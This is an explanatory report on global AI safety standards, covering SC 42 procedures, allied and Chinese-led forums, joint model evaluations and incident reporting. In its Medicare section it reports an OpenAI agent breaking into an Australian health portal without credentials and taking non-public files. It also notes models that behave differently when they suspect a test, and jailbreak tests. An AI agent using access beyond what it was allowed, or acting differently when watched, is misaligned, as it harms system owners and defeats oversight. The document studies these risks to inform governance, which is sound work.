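# Shared global standards for AI safety, and the cost of setting norms only among US allies

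## What AI standards are and who writes them

An AI standard is a published text that sets out how organisations should define, build, test or manage AI systems. International standards bodies began writing them in the late 2010s, and governments and companies have since added codes of conduct, summit declarations and shared testing methods, but they disagree over who should take part. The risks of AI cross borders because people in one country can use or misuse a model trained in another. The United States and China lead the field and are rivals, and several of the groups that write expectations for AI leave one of them out. China is not a member of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, and the United States is not a member of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*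 (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Shanghai audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

There are two competing approaches to setting AI standards. In allied norm-setting, the United States and its partners agree on rules among themselves, and other countries may adopt them later. In universal norm-setting, countries develop rules in a forum open to every state, including China. Both are happening at once, often with the same governments involved, and the resulting texts differ considerably in how binding they are.

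### Norms, standards, regulations and conformity assessment

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is written down or binding. One AI norm is that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should publish how they intend to handle severe risks. Sixteen companies accepted this norm when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes the commitments as voluntary and non-binding, and worries that companies under such arrangements will pick the guidelines that suit them.

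A technical standard is a published specification of terms, methods or requirements, usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks through which an organisation runs its AI work. It does not limit what a model may be able to do, so a company could satisfy it and still release a model that other people consider too dangerous.

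A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority can enforce. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and China's measures on labelling AI-generated content.

Conformity assessment is checking that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, so that buyers and regulators don't have to rely only on the company's word. For ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor examines a company's management system and issues a certificate if it meets the standard. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that do this auditing and certification.

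### How SC 42 makes a standard

SC 42, the central committee for international AI standards, is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some of these are private, so a national delegation is not always a government delegation. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency, represents China.

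ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, which must vote and contribute to meetings, and 26 observers, which may comment. More than 800 experts take part. By September 2025 the committee had 40 publications and 61 projects under way, on subjects including data quality, bias, explainability, AI system testing and AI incident reporting. ANSI runs the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027.

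The latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for all ISO and IEC committees, sets out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). This edition took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced, among other things, the separate supplement that SC 42's parent committee used to follow. If a national body now wanted a new standard on AI incident reports, the work would run as follows.

1. **Proposal.** The national body submits a justification, a nominated project leader and at least an outline of a draft. Participating members vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving members must also promise experts for the project. A country that votes no without giving a reason does not count in the total.
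2. **Working draft.** The project goes to a working group, whose experts write the text and proceed by consensus. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their countries.
3. **Committee draft.** The secretariat sends the text to all members of SC 42 for at least eight weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment it receives. Normally there is no formal vote. The chair judges whether the participating members have reached consensus, which here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have a right to a hearing and no right of veto.
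4. **Enquiry vote.** All national bodies in ISO and IEC, including those outside SC 42, have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments.
5. **Final vote and publication.** If the enquiry leads to technical changes, the national bodies usually vote again, over six weeks and with the same thresholds. Nobody may make technical changes after that. If the enquiry draft passed without needing any, it goes straight to publication.

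Under these thresholds, neither the United States nor China, with one vote each, can pass or block a standard without a fair number of other members. If all 49 participating members voted for or against a draft and nobody else voted, 13 votes against would defeat it, so it would need at least 37 in favour.

Voting is only one way to influence a standard. The working group settles most of a draft's content before the enquiry stage, and countries and companies that can pay experts to attend for years have more say in that group. The chair's judgement of consensus also matters. The Directives require chairs and working-group leaders to set aside their national positions, but compliance is hard to verify.

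The process is also slow. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that every project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an international standard. A project that misses the deadline lapses automatically. Three years is fast for a standard, but frontier developers replace their leading models several times in that period. Committees have quicker options. A Technical Specification skips the enquiry vote and suits a subject still under development. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for an urgent market need, requires only a simple majority of the participating members who vote.

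### How a voluntary text becomes binding

ISO and IEC cannot make anyone follow their standards. A standard becomes mandatory when someone else later decides to require it, which can happen in several ways.

Law is the most direct way to give a standard force. The EU AI Act states general requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies may choose another method, but most will prefer the standard because they would otherwise have to show for themselves that their method is good enough.

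International standards feed into this process. ISO and IEC members may republish an international standard as a national one, and SC 42 cooperates with JTC 21, the European committee that drafts standards to support the AI Act. The two committees and an IEC subcommittee plan a joint ballot on a series of specifications for AI in safety-related functions. Wording that American and Chinese experts have negotiated can reach European companies in this way.

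Trade law adds some pressure to write standards openly. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A WTO committee has defined six principles for deciding which standards count as international. One is openness, which means participation should be open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A standard that the United States and its allies wrote in a group closed to China, a WTO member, would have trouble meeting that test. Governments could still base regulations on it, but they would lose a useful defence in a trade dispute and would have to defend the regulations on other grounds.

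Buyers can make a standard compulsory for companies that want their business, even without legislation. A health ministry can state in a tender that it will consider only suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A bank can also require in a contract that its software supplier maintain an AI management system that conforms to the standard. A lapse is then a breach of contract, and the supplier may pass the same requirement on to its subcontractors. These requirements can bind companies in countries whose governments had no part in writing the standard.

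### Who gets a vote

ISO and IEC have countries as members, while other standards bodies have companies or individuals. This difference affects how far a government can control who takes part.

Companies take part in 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks from 3G onwards, by joining one of seven regional organisations in Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea, India or China. They can then send engineers to 3GPP meetings. The engineers try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can vote. Each member company has one vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent to pass. A country with many active telecoms firms therefore has many votes, and a government that restricts dealings with one company, as the United States did with Huawei in 2019, directly affects a 3GPP member.

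In some projects at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in New York, engineers join a working group and vote in their own names. A draft in these projects needs responses from at least 75 percent of the voters and 75 percent approval. Other IEEE projects use company membership instead. The IEEE's AI work includes the P7000 series on ethical questions in system design.

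None of these methods is neutral between the United States and China. National voting gives each of them one vote, the same as Luxembourg. Company voting favours whichever country has more firms willing to pay to attend, and individual voting favours countries with many engineers who have time to participate.

### The main forums

Most forums that deal with AI safety norms are political, and governments choose who takes part. The table is current as of November 2026, except where it shows an earlier date.

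| Forum | Purpose | Who belongs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Voluntary international AI standards | 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies (September 2025) | Yes; holds the chair and secretariat | Yes; led one working group in 2024 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU | Yes | No |
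| AI summits | Declarations and voluntary pledges | No fixed membership; hosts were the UK (2023), South Korea (2024), France (2025) and India (2026) | Took part; did not sign the 2025 Paris declaration | Took part; signed the 2023 and 2025 declarations |
| NAAIMES | Shared methods for evaluating advanced AI | Nine countries and the EU (July 2026) | Yes | No |
| UN bodies | A scientific panel of 40 experts and a dialogue between governments | Open to all 193 member states | Member state; voted against the panel's appointment | Member state |
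| WAICO | Cooperation and capacity-building, mainly for developing countries | 38 founding members | No | Yes; host and first to ratify |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It brings together government institutes that run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

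WAICO's membership is still growing. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The ministry's spokesman also spoke of moving the organisation into actual operation, so WAICO is for now better described as a founding agreement with members than as a working rule-maker. China has invited the United States to join, and its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, repeated the invitation shortly before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*).

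### A partial exclusion

China helps write technical standards for AI, although it is often described as shut out of AI governance. China, the United States and Russia are all listed as participating members in the record of the May 2026 meeting in São Paulo of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Within SC 42, the officer list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) names Ning Sun of SAC, China's national standards body, as head of working group 5, which covers computational approaches to AI. The previous head also came from SAC. The group's projects cover the efficiency of model training, inference and performance measurement, and its plans for five or more years ahead include a possible topic related to artificial general intelligence. Chinese companies also belong to 3GPP through the Chinese partner organisation.

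China is absent from the G7 process and from NAAIMES. Its absence from NAAIMES probably matters more for safety, because the institutes in that network work on how to measure the capabilities of advanced models, whereas SC 42 has concentrated on vocabulary, management systems, data and general testing methods. In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, building on a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The network has published the guidance, so Chinese evaluators can read it, but they had no part in writing it and do not take part in the meetings where members discuss material left out of public documents. Canada's institute, for example, has argued that evaluators should withhold sensitive details of biological, chemical and cyber tests.

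Other countries besides China also have grievances about representation. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that frameworks from the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Global Partnership on AI are gaining influence without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. SC 42 is more inclusive than many political groups, as more than a third of its national bodies come from developing countries. However, membership does not pay for experts to attend.

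Some of these governments can belong to both an American-led group and a Chinese-led one. The fullest public list of WAICO's first 29 signatories is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published by the car site Supercar Blondie. The list includes no G7 or EU countries, but it does include Kenya, which also belongs to NAAIMES, as does the United States.

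## How a shared standard reduces risk

A shared standard reduces risk only when it changes what people do, for example when a developer runs a test it would otherwise have skipped, or tells a government about an accident it would otherwise have kept quiet. A standard can do this by setting common terms, evaluation methods, thresholds that trigger safeguards, and rules for reporting incidents. Governments have done the most joint work on evaluation, and that work shows both why common methods help and how hard it is to agree on them.

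### Common terms

Test reports and legal duties depend on words, such as "evaluation", that people in the field still use differently. In guidance completed in 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and calls the whole exercise a "testing run". Others call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". A hospital told that a model has passed an evaluation therefore cannot know whether the model answered one list of questions or went through weeks of testing.

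The definition of "incident" matters even more, because it determines what must be reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include both events that caused harm and events that could have. If the definition covered only actual harm, a company could choose not to report a near miss, even though a near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident. OpenAI uses a different term, "misalignment", for behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. That includes a model hiding a mistake, even if nobody is harmed. If two countries choose different definitions, the same event may be reportable in one but not the other, and their incident statistics will not be comparable.

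### How two laboratories get different results from one model

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets to see whether their results would match. At first they did not. The percentage scores below come from Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

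| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | Length limits and the extraction of answers |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | Small remaining gap |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | Different instructions to the model |

The GSM8K gap came from the testing software. All three institutes asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A program then extracted the final answer from that text, so a correct solution could be marked wrong if the program missed the answer or a length limit cut the text short. After the institutes shared their code and logs and found the cause, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six points.

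The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the teams gave the model different instructions, not because anyone made a mistake. The US team spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the other scores are closer to what a casual user would get. Both are legitimate to measure, but a reader who sees only the numbers may think the laboratories disagree about the model. If a regulation required extra safeguards above a score of 80, only the American result would trigger them.

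A common testing method lowers risk by letting governments see where their results differ and correct the differences that are errors. They can then also rely on each other's tests instead of repeating all of them, which leaves more staff for tests that nobody has run yet.

### The multilingual joint test

The network's next exercise, in early 2025, dealt with a more practical problem. Developers do much of their safety work in English, and a safeguard that holds in English may fail in another language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

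The full English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Another language model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant without enabling harm. Human annotators also judged responses, and their verdict prevailed when the two disagreed.

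On average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent. Defences against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percent below the best other language for one model and 14 percent below for the other.

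The exercise also tested the AI judge. This may be the more useful result, since automated judging makes large-scale testing affordable. The judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was accepting responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test needed. The judge accepted the response because of the warnings, but the human annotator rejected it.

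These figures are indicative because they come from two models, mostly single runs, and few annotators per language. Translation also caused problems. Canada's team wrote the Cantonese prompts in the Hong Kong form of the language but judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts about misuse no longer made sense in that setting. No institute from China, which has the most speakers of Mandarin and Cantonese, took part.

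The work has already reached companies. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, refers to the exercise when discussing tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

A third exercise moved on to agents, AI systems that plan and use tools by themselves, and produced lower safety scores and less reliable judging. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best pass rate in any language on tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. One AI judge disagreed with humans in about 23 percent of cases, and another in about 28 percent. In a separate set of hacking tasks, faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models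 failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do, which is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a capable model look harmless.

### What the network could agree on

The 2026 guidance turns this experience into instructions for outside evaluators. They should define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and keep the questions they use to adjust prompts separate from those they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 percent of the questions go to adjusting prompts and the rest to the final score. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider and all settings, report the uncertainty of their results, and check any AI judge against human judgements on a sample. An evaluator who followed these instructions would probably have avoided the confusion of the 2024 pilot, or at least found its cause faster.

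The guidance is narrow, though, covering only ready-made tests that software can grade, and not how to interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break safeguards, most questions specific to agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person carry out a task such as making a weapon. Those exclusions cover much of what a government would want to know about a severe risk. The network reasonably chose to start with the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first, but these are also the easier ones to agree on.

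Members and companies had met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the questions that they left open:

- whether evaluators should always start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing they measure could lead to harm in the real world
- which measurements to prioritise when money and staff are short
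- how much to publish about tests of dangerous capabilities
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and settings, and not only the model inside it.

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Evaluators can report when a model writes that it suspects a test, but they have no settled way to measure suspicion it does not express. The guidance also leaves this question to researchers.

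### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A test result reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A threshold is a decision made in advance about which result requires which action. Setting it early helps because a company has strong reasons to find a result acceptable once its model is finished and a competitor is about to release one. A shared threshold also lets outsiders see when a company has failed to act.

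Developers have each written their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. Models with High capability must have safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability must have them during development as well. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for each type of risk. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and Western models and reported that none had crossed a red line.

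Given the politics, these schemes are surprisingly similar. The Chinese and American ones both cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and both call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. But they define most thresholds in words rather than numbers. One laboratory's "High" has no fixed relation to another's yellow line, and the developer usually decides for itself whether its model has reached either. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, including China's Zhipu AI, each agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, but they did not set a common one.

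An agreed threshold needs an agreed way to measure it. In the 2024 pilot, competent government laboratories got results more than nine points apart on one test, and a numerical limit would mean little until they had agreed on how to prompt the model. This is a reason to work on evaluation first, even though it delays the part of a standard that would restrain anyone.

### Incident reporting and the Medicare portal

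Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had been tasked with researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

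The Australian government learned of this in September:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email about 36 hours after it arrived. |
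| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later. He told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

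A reporting standard would have addressed only part of the delay. For almost eight weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A duty to report cannot shorten that kind of monitoring failure unless it comes with a duty to monitor. OpenAI then knew for at least another four weeks without telling the agency, and a reporting deadline would have applied to that period. The message took nine more days to reach the officials responsible for national cyber security because of the mailbox OpenAI had used. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it also attracted hoaxes. An agreed contact point could have saved most of those nine days.

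Australia and the United States are treaty allies, and both governments belong to the NAAIMES network. Australia's AI Safety Institute had helped the network test models, but it still learned of a real breach three months late. The network's members had agreed on ways to measure models but had no common rule on whom a developer should tell when one of its models enters another country's systems. China had nothing to do with the lack of a rule, and the allies could have agreed on one at any time. The case shows that a small, friendly group does not automatically produce the norms it needs.

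Some allied jurisdictions set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their most capable models, and a 2025 California law gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But these reports go to European and Californian authorities, so it is unclear who would inform other governments. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure in Australia was still at the company's discretion. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents.

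On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published its own norm, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six other cases. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which include incidents that affect a third party, have no fixed timetable. There are security reasons to delay publication, since revealing details of a hole before the owner has repaired it would help attackers. But OpenAI can warn the affected party privately long before it tells the public, so a useful standard would set a short deadline for the private warning and a longer one for publication.

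OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no common framework for disclosing misalignment incidents and hoped its own would be a first step, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The article reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, so late reporting is a problem among both US and Chinese developers.

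Wei and Heim's framework gives an idea of what a common rule would have to settle: the goal of the reporting system, who reports and to whom, which incidents count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. Almost all of these were unsettled in the Medicare case. The definition of an incident would have mattered, because a rule limited to proven harm might not have covered a breach in which OpenAI found no sign of access to personal data.

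On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and it plans a regulator that can fine companies if they do not quickly report cyber incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Albanese described the reporting duty as mandatory, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Legislation due in 2027 will determine how strict the duty is. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review also mentions Australian work on a global approach to common standards for incident reporting. Without common standards, a developer would have to keep track of each country's deadlines, definitions and reporting addresses during an emergency.

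### Chinese and Western safety documents

Chinese and Western experts mostly fear the same severe risks, which makes a common standard easier to write. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. The second version, from September 2025, already listed the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems. It also covered more familiar problems such as biased output, data leaks and effects on employment, and warned that flaws in an open-weight model can spread to every product built on it. Much of this list also appears in Western companies' frameworks, although those concentrate on a few extreme risks and leave most everyday harms to other policies.

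TC260's framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. China's binding AI rules are chiefly the 2023 measures on generative AI services and the later rules on labelling AI-generated content. A company normally has to register a chatbot and submit a safety assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. TC260's requirements for that assessment, published in 2024, list 31 risks and set numerical targets. For example, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer.

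Few Western documents are this exact. But many of the 31 risks concern content, including political content that the Chinese state forbids, and a model can meet all the targets even if no one has tested whether it could help with a biological weapon. China therefore requires testing, but that testing has limited coverage of the most severe risks. US companies have written detailed frameworks for those risks, mostly voluntarily, and the EU has gone furthest in legally requiring companies to assess them.

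The two sides also differ in what they publish. Concordia AI found in its 2025 survey of the field that Chinese output of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year, so China has plenty of people who could contribute to a common method. It also found that most leading Chinese developers published little about how they tested their models for severe risks. Exceptions include the Shanghai laboratory's results and the safety tests in DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. Other developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check those tests.

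A shared standard on severe misuse and loss of control therefore looks feasible in substance, but one on acceptable content does not, and there is little reason to attempt it. In the multilingual exercise, even friendly institutes struggled to apply the same idea of an unacceptable answer across legal systems.

### Civil aviation as a test case

Supporters of global AI standards often point to aviation, where rivals have followed common safety rules for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for pilot licences, aircraft, air traffic control and accident investigation. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that built, registered and operated the aircraft may take part. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, and other airlines and regulators can use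 its findings.

Flying has become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell roughly 97 percent, from about one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Common standards don't account for all of that, because engines also became more reliable over the same period, and simulators, radar and ground-proximity warnings improved. No one can observe how safe flying would have become without ICAO, but differences between countries provide some evidence. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by their safety record and found that the risk per boarding in the worst group was more than 30 times that in the best, which includes the United States, the EU and China. Nearly all these countries belong to ICAO and have the same standards on paper, so much of the difference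 must come from other things, such as money, training and the strength of the national regulator.

Universal membership does not explain the whole decline either, since Western aviation had been getting safer for years before the Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970. Common rules probably helped by letting lessons spread quickly between countries that were able and willing to apply them.

AI lacks several of the conditions that made shared standards work in aviation. A plane crash is visible and investigators can recover the wreckage, whereas OpenAI took almost two months to notice what its own agent had done. Certified aircraft designs change slowly and only with approval, while a developer can alter a model's behaviour overnight. Airlines and governments want passengers to trust aircraft, including foreign ones, but frontier AI's military and commercial value makes governments less willing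 to open it to inspection. Incident investigation is the aviation practice that transfers best to AI, because it needs little agreement on design and helps even when the parties compete.

### What standards cannot do

Aviation also shows that when regulators rely on one another's approvals, they save a great deal of work but can spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Regulators in many countries relied heavily on the US certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. That certification missed the danger in software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the US regulator did.

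If every institute used the same AI judge, and that judge accepted answers that begin with a warning but go on to give harmful help, all the institutes would make the same mistake and their agreement would look like confirmation. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes found an error in the GSM8K results because three teams had run the test separately and got different numbers. If they had all used the same software, they might have missed it. A good standard should therefore specify what evaluators measure and report, but leave some of them free to build the test in their own way.

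The other problem is that tests go out of date. When the institutes ran their pilot, they already thought GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 had become too easy to show differences between strong models. That did little harm in a trial of method, but a test written into law could stay there for years after it had stopped being useful to regulators. Even NAAIMES, which works faster than ISO and IEC with their three-year limit, took from November 2024 to 2026 to produce its first guidance. That guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves most questions about agents for later, although agents were already the systems causing the incidents when it appeared.

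## How much safety is lost when some developers are not covered

No AI safety standard covers every developer. Some companies reject the standards, and others are based in countries that had no part in writing them. How much safety is lost depends on the risk. For some risks, one careless developer can undo the work of all the rest, but for others, most of the benefit remains as long as most developers are careful.

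### The weakest, the sum and the best

AI safety is partly a public good, meaning something people can benefit from without paying for it and can use without leaving less for others. The supply of a public good can be the sum of everyone's contributions, as economists traditionally assumed, but Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it can also equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). His example of the weakest-link rule is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land, and the whole island floods if the weakest dike breaks.

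With contributions x₁ to xₙ and a total supply X, the rules apply to AI roughly as follows.

| Rule | Formula | AI example | Effect of one developer staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Preventing the release of a dangerous open-weight model | Can remove the protection for everyone |
| Sum | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | Reducing the number of accidents | Removes that developer's share |
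| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Published safety research | Small, unless that developer would have made the discovery |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If nine developers put strict safeguards on models that can help make a biological weapon, and a tenth releases an equally capable model as open-weight, people with bad intentions will use that one. This risk comes only from developers that can build such a model, so a careless company with a weak model does not add to it.

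Each developer that runs poorly monitored agents adds to the total risk of an accident, and each one that improves its monitoring reduces that risk, whatever the others do. Safety research is different because a method has to be discovered only once. A company in Hangzhou can read about a new way to detect deception in models even if its government never joined the group that paid for the work, although the company still has to choose to use the method.

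*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), whose authors include researchers from American, British and Chinese institutions, sorts safety work in a similar way. It places shared assessment standards under combined effort, basic monitoring in every country under the weakest link, and breakthroughs such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) under the best shot. The paper also identifies problems with the public-good label. The label can blur responsibility, because a handful of companies and states build the most advanced systems and could act without waiting for everyone else. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives rivals a reason not to share them.

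The rules also affect how hard people try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Free riding, or benefiting from a good without contributing to it, was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. This makes sense because a person who neglects their own dike gets flooded too, while someone waiting for a discovery can let others do the work. A government that understands the danger of an open-weight release therefore has its own reason to prevent one, even without an agreement. But a laboratory game leaves out much of what tempts an AI company, such as the customers and prestige it can win by releasing a strong model first.

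### An example with ten developers

Suppose that ten developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that one developer's accident does not make another's more or less likely. The numbers are invented. If pᵢ is the risk from developer i, the chance of at least one accident is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

Each bracket is the chance that one developer gets through the year without an accident, so multiplying them gives the chance that all ten do. Now suppose a standard cuts the risk to 0.1 percent for each developer that follows it.

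| Who follows the standard | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | 63% |
| Eight developers | 2.8% | 25% |
| All ten | 1.0% | 10% |

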